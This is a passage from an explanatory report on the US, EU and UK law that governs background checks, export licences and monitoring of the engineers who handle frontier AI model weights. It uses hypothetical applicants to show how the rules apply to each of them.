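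The officer records Hao's country as China and examines the work in detail. Some of the tests could produce military technical data, for which the State Department would almost certainly deny a licence, so the company can keep him off those tests. It should then consider whether he could do the rest of the job, or a similar one that involves nothing controlled. If weapons tests are the whole job and there is no other opening, the company can withdraw the offer with a good defence, because the work requires a licence he cannot get. The defence would be weaker if the company had assumed, without examining the work, that a Chinese citizen could not do it. Another order like that of 12 June would end Hao's access to the model at once.

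Anna, the British engineer who was once Russian, applies for the same job, and the recruiter asks her the same two questions. The export officer then asks for her citizenships and permanent residencies. Because the tests might produce military data, the officer also asks about her past citizenships, which would be unnecessary for a job that involved only civilian technology. Under the civilian rules she counts as British, so an exception may let her receive some information that Hao could not. Under the arms rules her former Russian citizenship also counts, and the company may have to keep her off the same tests as Hao.

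A colleague who had only ever been British would have a much better chance of getting a military licence. But he would have lost access to the models along with Anna and Hao under the order of 12 June, because it applied to every foreign person and made no exception for allies. If Anna or Hao later got a green card, the export restrictions would end for that person that day, even though their relatives, past and loyalties had not changed.

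## US law on collecting and using background data

A developer that wants to know about an engineer's debts, convictions or foreign business usually pays an outside firm to do some of the research. Under the main federal statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the result is a consumer report, and the engineer has rights over it. Besides credit information, a consumer report can include information on a person's character, reputation or way of life that a reporting agency supplies for decisions on hiring, promotion, reassignment or retention. The rules therefore protect an existing employee who wants to join the model-weights team as well as a new applicant.

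### One report under federal law

The company in the earlier example might pay an outside firm to check Zhao, the engineer with an undeclared post at a Chinese university. Under the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, it would first have to tell him, in a document that contains nothing else, that it may obtain a report, and get his written permission. Courts enforce the separate-document rule strictly. In *Gilberg v. California Check Cashing Stores* (2019), the Ninth Circuit ruled that an employer had broken it by adding disclosures to the document that were meant to satisfy state laws.

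If the firm will interview people who know Zhao, the company must tell him so and, if he asks in writing, describe the nature and scope of the investigation. The *Fair Credit Reporting Act*, as published by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also bars the firm from reporting a damaging remark from an interview unless it has taken reasonable steps to confirm the remark with an independent source, or the speaker is the best possible source.

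The report on Zhao lists the university post and a conviction for fraud. He holds the post, but the conviction belongs to another man with the same name. Before rejecting him because of the report, the company must send him a copy and a summary of his rights. PogoWasRight's *Background checks* describes this as a chance to review the report and explain anything negative. The statute does not specify how long the company must wait for his reply, though many employers allow about five working days.

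Zhao can also dispute the conviction with the firm, which generally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete what it cannot verify. The company does not have to keep the job open in the meantime. If it rejects him, it must send a final notice that explains his right to dispute the report and to get another free copy within 60 days. Even if his dispute succeeds, the company can still reject him over the post he hid, because the FCRA does not regulate how the company weighs the facts.

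The FCRA's national-security exception covers only federal agencies investigating access to classified information or its possible loss, so a private company cannot use it to protect its model weights. An agency can act against someone without first sending them the report if its head finds in writing that sending it would, for example, compromise classified information. When the investigation ends, the agency must still give them a copy with any classified parts removed.

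### What California adds

Most frontier developers are based in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies in addition to the FCRA. The FCRA's extra rules on investigative reports apply only to reports that draw on interviews. California Civil Code section 1786.2 covers information about character or way of life obtained "through any means", so a search of court records can be enough to bring a report under the ICRAA. A separate California law covers reports limited to credit records from creditors.

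Under section 1786.16 of the California Civil Code, the company must tell Zhao which firm will investigate him, why, and what the investigation will cover. It must also give him a box to tick if he wants a copy of the report. If he ticks it, the company must send the copy within three business days of receiving the report, even if it plans to hire him. Under federal law, the company has to send him a copy only if it intends to act against him.

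California also limits how far back the firm can look. Federal law generally keeps most adverse information older than seven years out of reports, but it exempts convictions and lifts the limit for jobs paying $75,000 or more, and engineers at frontier developers earn far more than that. The California Civil Code (2009) makes no exception for high salaries and applies the seven-year limit to convictions too. If Zhao had left his Chinese post eight years ago, the firm might have to leave it out as old adverse information, though the company could still ask him about it directly.

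An employer can avoid the seven-year limit if a government regulator explicitly requires it to check for older records. The vetting help the White House offered in NSPM-11 is voluntary, so it would not meet that condition.

Repeated checks are also harder in California. According to a bill from the California Legislature (2019), federal law lets an employer get permission at any time during employment, while ICRAA works differently. Employers' lawyers commonly advise getting new permission for each report. A developer that pays a firm to recheck its staff every year should therefore plan to get their permission every year.

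Under California's *Civil Code Section 1786.50-1786.60* (2010), a person who sues individually over a company's mistake can recover actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. If a company made the same mistake with 80 people on its most sensitive teams and each of them sued, it could owe at least $800,000. Employees cannot waive these rights, even in exchange for money.

### Does ICRAA prevent counterintelligence checks?

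Lyons told senators that ICRAA "in effect" prevents companies from assessing employees for foreign influence. He argued that a company should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it is assessing. This worry has some basis, because a foreign intelligence service could send several applicants to a company, compare their reports and learn which ties the investigators had missed.

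But the statute does not ban such assessments. Much of it covers only outside firms that charge for their reports, and it does not cover most background investigations by a company's own staff. If the security team at Zhao's prospective employer found his name on the university's website, ICRAA would not require the company to show him the finding. Anthropic and OpenAI have both hired former intelligence personnel, so they can do much of this research themselves. A small start-up may have no such team, and Lyons's complaint is stronger for companies that need outside help.

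California Civil Code section 1786.53 requires an employer that does its own background research to give the person a copy of any public record it finds of an arrest, conviction, lawsuit, tax lien or judgment, usually within seven days. The person can waive the copy in advance, but the employer must still provide it if it uses the record against them. In-house research that includes a dossier bought from a data company may also fall under the rules for outside reports.

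Even if the company used an outside firm, Zhao might not learn who had talked about him. Both the federal and California acts let the firm withhold sources it used only for an investigative report, although he might obtain them through a lawsuit. ICRAA also preserves existing protection for lawyers' confidential advice and work, but sending every background check through a company's lawyers would not necessarily make the results confidential.

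ICRAA's notice and copy requirements do not apply when an employer investigates a person it suspects of wrongdoing or misconduct. If a colleague reported that an engineer was photographing his screen, the company could hire investigators without warning him. It could not use this exception to secretly investigate every engineer born in China, because birthplace is not evidence of misconduct.

The federal exception for investigations also covers checks on whether staff comply with an employer's written policies. Littler's *FACT and How It Affects FCRA and Employment Investigations* notes that the policies must predate the investigation. A developer with a written rule against undeclared foreign posts might be able to have an outside firm check its existing staff without the usual federal notices. California's exception requires suspicion, so ICRAA could still require notice and permission.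 Lyons's claim fits these routine checks by outside firms best, but even here the law requires openness and does not forbid the check.

Neither exception helps much with applicants. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Closes Investigation Against Health Care Provider* (2015) reports the FTC staff's view that the federal exception covers only current employees. An employer that uses the federal exception and then punishes someone must give that person a summary of the findings but need not name its sources.

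### Overriding state law or relying on the government

Lyons wants Congress to override ICRAA for checks on foreign ties. Just Security suggests overriding only procedural requirements, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. Congress has already overridden state law on several subjects through the FCRA.

Overriding ICRAA would achieve less than Lyons suggests. Companies could stop automatically sending copies of reports to people they planned to hire, but the FCRA would still require them to show an applicant an outside firm's report before rejecting the applicant because of it. Companies could keep a damaging assessment secret only if Congress also changed federal law.

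Just Security also suggests that the government keep the sensitive facts and send the company only a recommendation on access. An agency that did this for free would fall outside ICRAA's definition of a reporting agency, which covers those that charge fees, and probably outside the federal definition too. The company would then have nothing sensitive to disclose, but it would be acting on a recommendation without being able to examine the facts behind it.

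The government cannot share everything it knows, either. The FBI can obtain a person's credit file for a counterintelligence investigation, but the FCRA lets it share the file mainly with other federal agencies. Giving the company a recommendation without reasons might not break that rule, but explaining the recommendation could.

People need to see their files because investigators make mistakes that sometimes only the subject can recognise. *California Civil Code section 1786* cites privacy and the growth of identity theft as reasons for regulating these reports. Someone whose identity a North Korean worker has stolen could appear to have a secret second job, like Zhao, and might not know about it until the report arrived. Because malicious insiders are rare, most people whom a check flags are innocent, as the earlier arithmetic showed, so a company that hears their explanations will also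 lose fewer good employees.

Congress could protect both interests by extending the summary that follows a misconduct investigation to applicants for the few most sensitive jobs. The company would have to tell Zhao that it had found an undeclared post in Shenzhen, but not who told it or how it searched. To be useful, the summary would have to come before the decision and name the post, because a phrase like "foreign influence concerns" would give him nothing to correct.

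### Criminal records

Some kinds of information are off limits even if the person agrees to a background report. The table shows the main limits for a private developer in California.

| Information | Main limit | When a developer may still use it | National-security exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convictions | No questions before a conditional offer | If the conviction bears on the duties of the job | Under Title VII, for jobs covered by a government security programme |
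| Credit reports | Banned for most jobs | For jobs with access to confidential business information, among others | None specific to national security |
| Polygraphs | Banned for most private employers | In some investigations of a specific loss | For federal agencies testing their own staff and some contractors' staff |
| Health | No questions about disability before an offer | If the questions are job-related and everyone entering the same job gets them | None for private companies |
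| Genetic data and relatives' illnesses | Employers may not request them | In a few narrow cases, such as accidental discovery | None |
| Private social media | Employers may not request access | When relevant to an investigation of alleged misconduct or lawbreaking | None for private companies |

California's Fair Chance Act generally prevents an employer from asking about or considering convictions until it has made a conditional offer, according to *Fair Chance Act*, a fact sheet on the City of Sacramento website. *CA Fair Chance Act (Ban the Box)* adds that the law covers employees seeking promotion or undergoing a background check. A developer that rechecks its staff therefore has to follow the act each time it considers their convictions.

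To withdraw an offer because of a conviction, the employer must assess the individual case. It must show that the conviction has a direct and adverse relationship with the job's specific duties, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Additional Modifications to Text of Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations* (2023). For a job handling model weights, a recent conviction for stealing trade secrets would meet that test, but a 15-year-old conviction for shoplifting almost certainly would not.

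The employer must also send a preliminary decision and give the applicant at least five business days to respond, plus five more if the applicant disputes the record and is gathering evidence. This would give Zhao time to show that the fraud conviction belonged to someone else. The act exempts jobs for which another law requires a criminal check, but a company's own security policy does not qualify a job for that exemption.

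Mondaq reports that California is checking compliance more closely after complaints from applicants and employees. HRMorning's *Employer Pays $93K Over Revoked Job Offer* describes a settlement by the City of Signal Hill, which allegedly withdrew an offer to a water systems operator without the required individual assessment. The job involved treating groundwater, so employers are not exempt from this assessment when the work affects public safety.

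Title VII can also restrict a policy that looks neutral. If a ban on people with convictions excludes one racial group much more often than others, the employer must show that the ban is job-related and necessary for the business. In these "disparate impact" cases, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The same argument could apply to a foreign-ties questionnaire that mostly excludes people of Chinese origin.

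The federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority (Executive Order 14281). Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes this as a dramatic change for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which had long used the theory to challenge hiring practices. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion questioning whether the EEOC's interpretation is constitutional, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

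Neither step repealed Title VII, so rejected applicants can still sue under it, though courts may eventually adopt the Justice Department's view. California separately bans using convictions in ways that have an unjustified adverse impact on a protected group, and the executive order does not affect that ban. A developer there would be unwise to drop its individual assessments in response to weaker federal enforcement.

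### Debts, polygraphs and health

Frontier developers in California can justify credit checks more easily than most employers there. California law bans the checks for most jobs, but Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) lists an exception for positions with access to proprietary or confidential information. Engineers who work with model weights or training code should qualify, but a receptionist probably would not. The employer must state in its notice which exception it is using, according to *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

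California Civil Code section 1785.20.5 also requires that any copy of the credit report given to the person be free and provided at the same time as the employer's. Federal bankruptcy law prohibits a private employer from dismissing someone solely because they have been bankrupt. The evidence that debt predicts misuse is weak, so this exception is of only modest value to a developer.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from even suggesting a lie detector test to applicants or staff. An employer can request one while investigating a specific loss from, for example, theft or industrial espionage, if it reasonably suspects an employee who had access to the property involved. The employer must explain its suspicion in writing beforehand and cannot dismiss the employee based on the test result alone. California also prohibits private employers from making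 a polygraph a condition of employment.

Federal agencies can test their own staff, and some defence and intelligence agencies can also test contractors' employees. If a frontier developer did classified work for the NSA, the agency could test the engineers on that project, but the developer could not use the agency's exemption to test its other engineers.

The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking about disabilities or requiring medical examinations before a job offer. After an offer, an employer may ask about disabilities, provided it treats everyone entering the same kind of job alike. California also requires the questions to be job-related and necessary. These rules can cover psychological tests. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a personality test designed partly to diagnose mental illness was a medical examination, even though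 the company said it used the test only to measure personality traits. A developer screening applicants for paranoia would face the same restrictions.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 limits what employers can ask about relatives' health during vetting, because it treats a relative's illness as genetic information. A security officer may ask an engineer why he sends $2,000 a month to Tehran, but not whether his mother has cancer, even if medical bills would explain the payments. If he volunteers that explanation, the company must keep it confidential. It can record that he explained the payments and leave out the illness.

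Consent to an ordinary background report does not cover medical information. The FCRA generally requires specific written consent for that information and a reason why it is relevant to the job.

### Private social-media accounts

California employers may not ask applicants or staff for passwords to personal social-media accounts, or tell them to log in while a manager watches. They may ask an employee for personal content they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of alleged misconduct or lawbreaking, but may use it only for that investigation. They may also ask for the password to a company-owned device.

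Public posts are easier to review, but they can reveal a person's religion, health or politics, which an employer generally may not hold against them. A company can reduce this risk by having someone outside the hiring team read the posts and pass on only information relevant to security, such as an undisclosed job abroad. If the company pays an outside firm to compile the posts, the consumer-report rules apply.

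Under a 2016 policy, security-clearance investigators may collect applicants' public social-media posts but may not demand passwords or make applicants log in to private accounts. A developer that sought such access would be asking for more than the government asks of people who handle state secrets.

### Employees' right to see in-house files

The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered job applicants and employees of larger companies since January 2023. Employees can ask what personal information the company holds about them, get a copy and ask for mistakes to be corrected, so the company can keep less of its in-house research secret than ICRAA alone would allow. The act largely exempts information that the FCRA already regulates, so it matters most for questionnaires, access logs and the security team's own notes.

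In 2022 California's attorney general concluded that the right to see personal information under the California Consumer Privacy Act covers conclusions a company draws about someone. An engineer could therefore have the right to see an internal note that rates them a "high risk of foreign influence". The company could still withhold trade secrets, legally privileged material and information whose disclosure would violate other people's privacy. But the act has no general exception for counterintelligence, so a developer should write vetting notes assuming the subject may read them.

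Employees can ask the company to delete information or limit its use of sensitive details, including citizenship and immigration status, but the company can refuse where it needs the information for security. The company must tell people how long it will keep their data, or how it will decide how long, and collect no more than it reasonably needs. These rules would make it hard to justify keeping every rejected applicant's family history indefinitely in case it became useful.

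The state has begun to enforce these rights for job applicants. In September 2025 the retailer Tractor Supply agreed to pay $1.35 million over alleged privacy violations, including failing to tell applicants about their rights.

### Automated decisions

Two sets of California rules apply when software helps decide who gets a job or a promotion. Since October 2025, the state's civil-rights regulations have covered automated systems that make employment decisions or help people make them. An employer is responsible if such a system discriminates unlawfully, even if a manager makes the final choice. Sanctions-screening software that repeatedly delays applicants with Chinese names could therefore cause legal trouble for an employer, even though a reviewer eventually clears them. Employers must also keep the related records for four years.

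The state's privacy regulator has added rules for software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in significant decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. The rules took effect in January 2026, but companies already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main requirements. They will have to tell people about the software beforehand and, if asked, explain how it produced a decision. In many cases they must also let people opt out or appeal to a human who can change the result.

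A developer can avoid most of these requirements by keeping a person in charge of the decision, but a manager who simply approves every score does not count. The reviewer must understand the score, consider other relevant information and have the authority to reject the score. The analyst who investigated Dana's transfer from Lisbon would probably qualify. If the software had flagged the transfer and the company had dismissed Dana without such a review, the new rules would probably apply.

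## European and British law

An engineer's signature on a background-check form gives a company in San Francisco most of the permission it needs, but carries much less legal weight in Paris or London. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires employers to have a legal reason for each kind of information they collect about staff. Britain has kept its own, similar version since leaving the EU. Fines under the EU version can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

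### A legal reason for each question

Consent is one of the grounds the GDPR allows for processing personal data, but it is valid only if the person could refuse without suffering for it, and someone who needs a job usually can't. A developer would more often rely on its "legitimate interests". It must show that it has a real interest, such as preventing the theft of model weights, that the check is necessary to protect that interest, and that the applicant's interests do not outweigh it. A developer can more easily justify asking about foreign employers when the applicant is an engineer who could copy the weights than when the applicant is a recruiter without access to them.

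The timing of a check also matters. Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2732* records that the Spanish regulator fined Plataforma Cabanillas €100,000 in May 2025. The company had asked applicants for criminal-record certificates before inviting them to interview, so it was collecting sensitive information about people it might never hire.

Britain has loosened the test slightly. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists purposes for which a company need not weigh its interests against the individual's, including safeguarding national security. A developer could argue that protecting its model weights serves that purpose, but a court might find that the developer is only protecting its property.

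Stricter rules apply to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health, sexual orientation and trade union membership. An employer that relies on a legitimate interest to process such data also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as a specific duty under employment law. A European employer would therefore struggle to justify the questions about political allegiance that US clearance investigators ask.

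Nationality is not a special category of personal data, but answers to a questionnaire about foreign ties can easily reveal information that is. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian anti-corruption declarations, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules for special categories applied. A list of an engineer's relatives could similarly reveal ethnic origin or religion. A company can reduce this problem by asking whether any close relative works for a foreign government, rather than for every relative's name.

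The same rules cover biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. This makes it harder to adopt NIST's highest level of identity checking in Europe, because the organisation has to keep a fingerprint or facial image. An employer would have to show why a less intrusive method, such as handing over the laptop in person, would not be enough.

A company must write an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people, describing the risks and how it will limit them. Deep vetting or continuous monitoring of staff would normally require one. Employees can also ask for a copy of the information the company holds about them, including a security officer's opinion of them, subject to exceptions that vary by country.

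### Decisions by software

The GDPR generally prohibits decisions made solely by software if they seriously affect a person. The exceptions are explicit consent, a law that permits the decision, and necessity for a contract. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as such a decision if the company buying it relies heavily on it. The rule would still apply to a developer that rejected everyone with a high risk score from an outside screening firm, even if a manager signed the rejection letters.

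A Dutch case involving Uber gives an idea of what human review requires. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how four drivers challenged the loss of their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not proved that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The analyst who phoned Dana about her file transfer would come much closer to this standard.

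Britain's 2025 act relaxed its version of the rule. Employers there may leave more decisions to software if they tell the person, let them respond and offer human review, but the tighter limits still apply to special-category data.

### Criminal records

Article 10 of the GDPR allows a company to handle data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it and protects the people concerned. A good reason for checking criminal records is therefore not enough on its own, and what companies may check varies greatly by country.

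In February 2022 Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD (2022), fined Amazon Road Transport Spain €2 million for requiring freelance drivers to supply certificates showing that they had no criminal record. Hogan Lovells' *Criminal background checks in Spain* explains that the drivers' consent could not make up for the lack of a law permitting the practice. BDK Advokati's *Spain* adds that even a clean certificate counts as criminal-record data. Otherwise an employer could ask everyone for a certificate and infer that anyone who failed to provide one had a conviction.

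By the same reasoning, a developer in Madrid could not demand certificates from the staff who handle its model weights unless a Spanish law allowed it, no matter how much harm a theft could cause.

The British version, *Processing of personal data relating to criminal convictions and offences* (2020), also requires authorisation in law, but British law is more permissive. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, says an employer must meet one of the conditions in Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018. One is consent. Another applies when the check is necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts and asking for consent would defeat its purpose.

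For most jobs in England and Wales, the employer can ask for a basic check from the Disclosure and Barring Service, a government body. It shows only "unspent" convictions, meaning a set period has not yet passed. A prison sentence of a year or less becomes spent a year after it ends. More detailed checks are available only for jobs on an official list, which includes work with children but not handling model weights. It is a crime for an employer to make applicants request their own police file and hand it over.

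French employers can ask to see an applicant's "Bulletin no. 3", an extract from the criminal record, if the job justifies it, but they generally may not keep a copy. The extract mostly lists unsuspended prison sentences of more than two years, so many fraud convictions never appear on it.

In Germany an employer may ask about convictions relevant to the job, but an applicant may lie when asked a question the employer had no right to ask. The Federal Labour Court applied this principle in 2012 to a teacher who had concealed criminal investigations that prosecutors had dropped, and ruled that his employer could not dismiss him for the false answer. A developer that treats every false answer on its questionnaire as grounds for dismissal would therefore have to make sure that each question is lawful in Germany.

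### Works councils and monitoring

National law can also give employees a collective say. In Germany, staff can elect a works council to represent them. Where one exists, the employer needs its agreement on the contents of personnel questionnaires and on technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, which includes most software that flags unusual file transfers. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. A company can still vet and monitor its staff, but it has to negotiate who sees the results and when an alert justifies reading someone's messages.

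The equivalent body in France has no veto, but a company with at least 50 employees must tell it about recruitment methods and consult it before introducing monitoring. British employers generally have no comparable duty to inform and consult staff representatives unless they have made an agreement with staff or a union. The French company must also tell individual applicants and employees how it will collect information about them.

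All three countries belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, under which employees keep some privacy at work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romanian courts had failed to protect an engineer whose employer read his private messages on an account meant for clients. Among other things, those courts had not established whether he had been warned about the extent of the monitoring. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the court accepted ten days of hidden filming in a supermarket because the manager reasonably suspected serious theft.

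An AI developer can therefore investigate a suspected thief quietly, but it should tell staff in advance about routine logging. The ICO's 2023 guidance on monitoring likewise reserves covert monitoring for exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to let an employer use evidence from software that recorded a web developer's every keystroke, because the employer had installed it without any concrete suspicion.

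### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but none had become law by early December 2026. Member states agreed their position in October (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). They cannot begin final negotiations until the European Parliament agrees its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

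The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, does not mention Article 10 in its recitals on the GDPR, so that article's limits on the use of criminal records look likely to survive. The draft would make it easier to confirm someone's identity by their face or fingerprint, but only if that person keeps sole control of the biometric data, so it would not help an employer that stored readable facial images of its engineers.

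Two other proposals could affect vetting more. The first would let a company show that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The second concerns employees' right to see their files. Turki reports that under the Commission's version, an employer might refuse a request by arguing that the employee wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The Council's May draft concentrates on requests that are demonstrably intended to abuse the right, such as when someone offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. An engineer who lost her access over a mistaken report would have a much better chance of seeing that report under the Council's wording.

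The EU has agreed to delay parts of its AI Act. According to NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment will now apply from 2 December 2027. The GDPR already applies to these systems.

### Rules that call for background checks

Other EU rules push companies towards more vetting. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers businesses on which the economy depends. A 2024 regulation implementing it requires companies to verify their employees' backgrounds "to the extent feasible" (quoted in Cyberday's *Verification of background*). They must decide which roles need a check and complete it before the person starts in the role. The check must be proportionate and comply with other laws.

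*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* names cloud and data-centre providers among those it covers, but not AI developers. It clearly covers a company such as Google, which sells cloud computing. It covers a developer that only sells access to its models only if that service counts as cloud computing.

The regulation is also a doubtful basis for checking criminal records, because it doesn't mention them. By contrast, a separate directive on critical infrastructure explicitly provides for criminal-record checks on people in sensitive roles, subject to national law, but it exempts digital infrastructure from that provision.

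The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is aimed directly at frontier developers. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to run background checks on employees and contractors who "have or might reasonably obtain read or write access to unreleased model parameters", meaning the weights. They also promise to check people who can access the systems that control access to the weights, which would include some administrators who never work on a model.

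It does not extend to an engineer who knows the training methods but cannot reach the weights, or to someone who can only lower a model's safeguards. The chapter also calls for training staff to recognise insider threats, limiting how many people have less protected access to the weights, and "periodic personnel integrity testing". The last phrase could mean anything from a staged approach by a fake recruiter to a questionnaire about honesty.

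The code is voluntary. Its drafters expected the security chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still provide the adequate cybersecurity that the AI Act requires, but can do so in other ways. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

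Signing the code gives a company no new right to collect information. The code does not specify what a background check must contain, and a voluntary promise is not the legal authorisation that Article 10 requires. A developer can probably keep the promise in Spain by checking identity, past employers and foreign business interests. If it also demands criminal-record certificates, the code is unlikely to protect it from a fine like Amazon's.

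### Nationality

The EU's race directive of 2000 bans discrimination at work based on racial or ethnic origin, but expressly excludes differences in treatment based on nationality. Governments wanted to keep control over immigration, and the EU treaties already had their own rules on nationality. The Court of Justice read the directive narrowly in a 2017 case about a Danish lender that had asked a Danish citizen for extra identity documents because he was born in Bosnia. The court held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin, and found no discrimination.

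Free-movement law fills part of the gap by protecting EU citizens who work in other member states. It binds private employers, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2000 in a case against an Italian bank. An AI developer in Paris therefore cannot turn away an Italian applicant for not being French. Free-movement law does not protect a Chinese citizen, but a separate directive gives most non-EU citizens with long-term resident status equal access to jobs.

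National law often goes further than EU law. France prohibits discriminating against people because they belong to a particular "nation", and Irish law explicitly covers nationality. Germany's equality act follows the EU model and covers ethnic origin but not nationality as such. A German employer that rejected only Chinese citizens could still face a claim that it was really selecting by ethnic origin.

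British law treats nationality as part of race, so a London employer that refuses someone for being Chinese, or for being American, is open to a claim of race discrimination, for which compensation has no upper limit. In *Ealing v. Race Relations Board* (1972), the House of Lords ruled that a ban on discrimination by "national origins" did not cover a council that had kept a Polish citizen off its housing list because he was not British. The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction between national origin and nationality a year later in *Espinoza*. Parliament reversed the British rule by adding nationality to the law in 1976, and the Equality Act 2010 kept it, but Congress never made the same change to Title VII.

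The Equality Act has an exception for anything that is proportionate "for the purpose of safeguarding national security". Private employers can invoke it without a government programme, which the security exception in Title VII requires. But a company that excluded everyone of one nationality would have to explain why it needed to do so when it could have examined individual ties. A similar exception in the Data Protection Act can free a company from showing someone their file, but the company still needs a lawful basis to collect the information.

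In the EU, national security is the responsibility of each member state, and a private employer can't simply declare that its own vetting is a matter of national security. Free-movement law allows restrictions for public security, but only in response to a real and serious threat.

### US export rules in a European office

US export controls still apply to American technology when it is abroad. If a London office receives controlled American technology, showing it to an engineer from a third country can require a US licence, just as a deemed export does inside the United States. The company may then break US law if it gives the engineer access, or face a discrimination claim if it refuses.

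The Equality Act protects employers that distinguish by nationality because British legislation or a British minister requires it, but not those that do so because the US government requires it. An employer following US rules could argue that the job requires someone who may lawfully see the technology, but it would have to convince a tribunal that excluding an engineer was proportionate. It would have a stronger case if it had applied for a licence to give the engineer access and looked for other work the engineer could do.

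The GDPR likewise lets an employer collect data to meet a legal obligation only if the obligation arises under EU or national law. The US arms rules don't qualify, so a Paris office that asks about past citizenships to comply with them would have to rely on its legitimate interests and limit the question to people who need the technology. The substantive-contacts test was meant to ease this conflict, but it requires more personal information than a passport check does.

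The June 2026 order would have been harder to reconcile with European law, because it covered every foreign person wherever they were. If Anthropic had restored access only to Americans in its London office, its British engineers could have complained of discrimination in their own country. The company shut off the models for everyone, so it did not treat its staff differently.

### Clearances and screening in Britain

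The UK government's *Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2024) sets out the checks that an employer makes after a provisional job offer and before any government security clearance. The standard applies to people who work in or for the government, and passing it does not give them clearance.

| Level | Typical access | Main checks | Usual time living in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard | Routine government work | Identity, right to work, recent jobs, unspent convictions | No fixed period |
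| Counter-Terrorist Check | People, places or information useful to terrorists | Also police and security-service records | 3 years |
| Security Check | Regular access to Secret material | Also credit records | 5 years |
| Developed Vetting | Regular access to Top Secret material | Also detailed interviews, references and a review of finances | 10 years |

A government department or an approved contractor must sponsor anyone seeking a British clearance, and the role must need one. As in the United States, handling model weights would not by itself qualify. British clearances are more open to foreigners than American ones because only some posts require citizenship. Serving staff and contractors who lose a clearance can eventually appeal to an independent panel, but people refused one when they first apply for a job cannot.

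Private employers without a sponsor can use a commercial standard. The NPSA's *Employment screening* describes BS 7858, which the security industry uses. It covers identity, education, employment, criminal records and finances over at least three years, with no unexplained gap longer than 31 days. The standard lets employers finish the checks up to 12 or 16 weeks after the person starts work. The NPSA recommends finishing them before the first day if possible, which is safer for jobs where one afternoon's access could be enough to cause serious harm.

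The ICO has long advised employers to vet only where there is a significant risk that they can't address less intrusively, and to save detailed checks for the successful candidate. A developer could follow that advice by using BS 7858 for the team with access to model weights and a simpler identity and employment check for most other staff.

### One job in three cities

Suppose a developer has the same opening in San Francisco, London and Paris for an engineer who will handle unreleased model weights. Ying, a Chinese citizen, has a work visa wherever she applies. Three years ago a court there gave her a six-month suspended sentence for fraud. Her brother works for a ministry in Beijing.

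| Question | San Francisco | London | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a normal check show the conviction? | Yes, for seven years | No, it is spent | No, the sentence was too short and was suspended |
| Can the company check her debts? | Yes, with notice, for this role | Yes, within limits, if it can justify the check | Hardly, because employers cannot consult the national register of missed repayments |
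| Can it ask about her brother? | Yes, if it asks everyone in the role | Yes, after an impact assessment | Yes, if the question bears directly on the job and she knows how the company will use the answer |
| Does the law protect her nationality? | Partly, through section 1981 | Yes, as part of race | Yes, under the labour code |
| Could the government check her? | Only through voluntary help or a special authorisation for classified work | Only if a classified contract requires it | Yes, if the office is a restricted zone |

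The San Francisco office would learn about the fraud after making a conditional offer. Before withdrawing the offer, it would have to decide whether the offence bears on the job, which is arguable for a role that depends on trust, and give Ying a chance to respond. In London, she may lawfully keep quiet about a spent conviction, and the company may not hold it against her if it finds out. The Paris office would probably never know about the fraud.

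All three offices can fairly ask about her brother's job, provided they would treat a British or French engineer with a brother in that ministry the same way. The company could offer her work without access to the model weights while it looks into how close she and her brother are and whether anyone has approached either of them.

French law gives the developer an option in Paris that it lacks in the other cities. A ministry can designate sensitive laboratories and company sites as restricted zones, where nobody may work without the ministry's favourable opinion. If the developer had arranged this for its weights team, officials would check Ying without her needing a security clearance. The company would receive an opinion based on records it cannot see, but might not be told the reasons.

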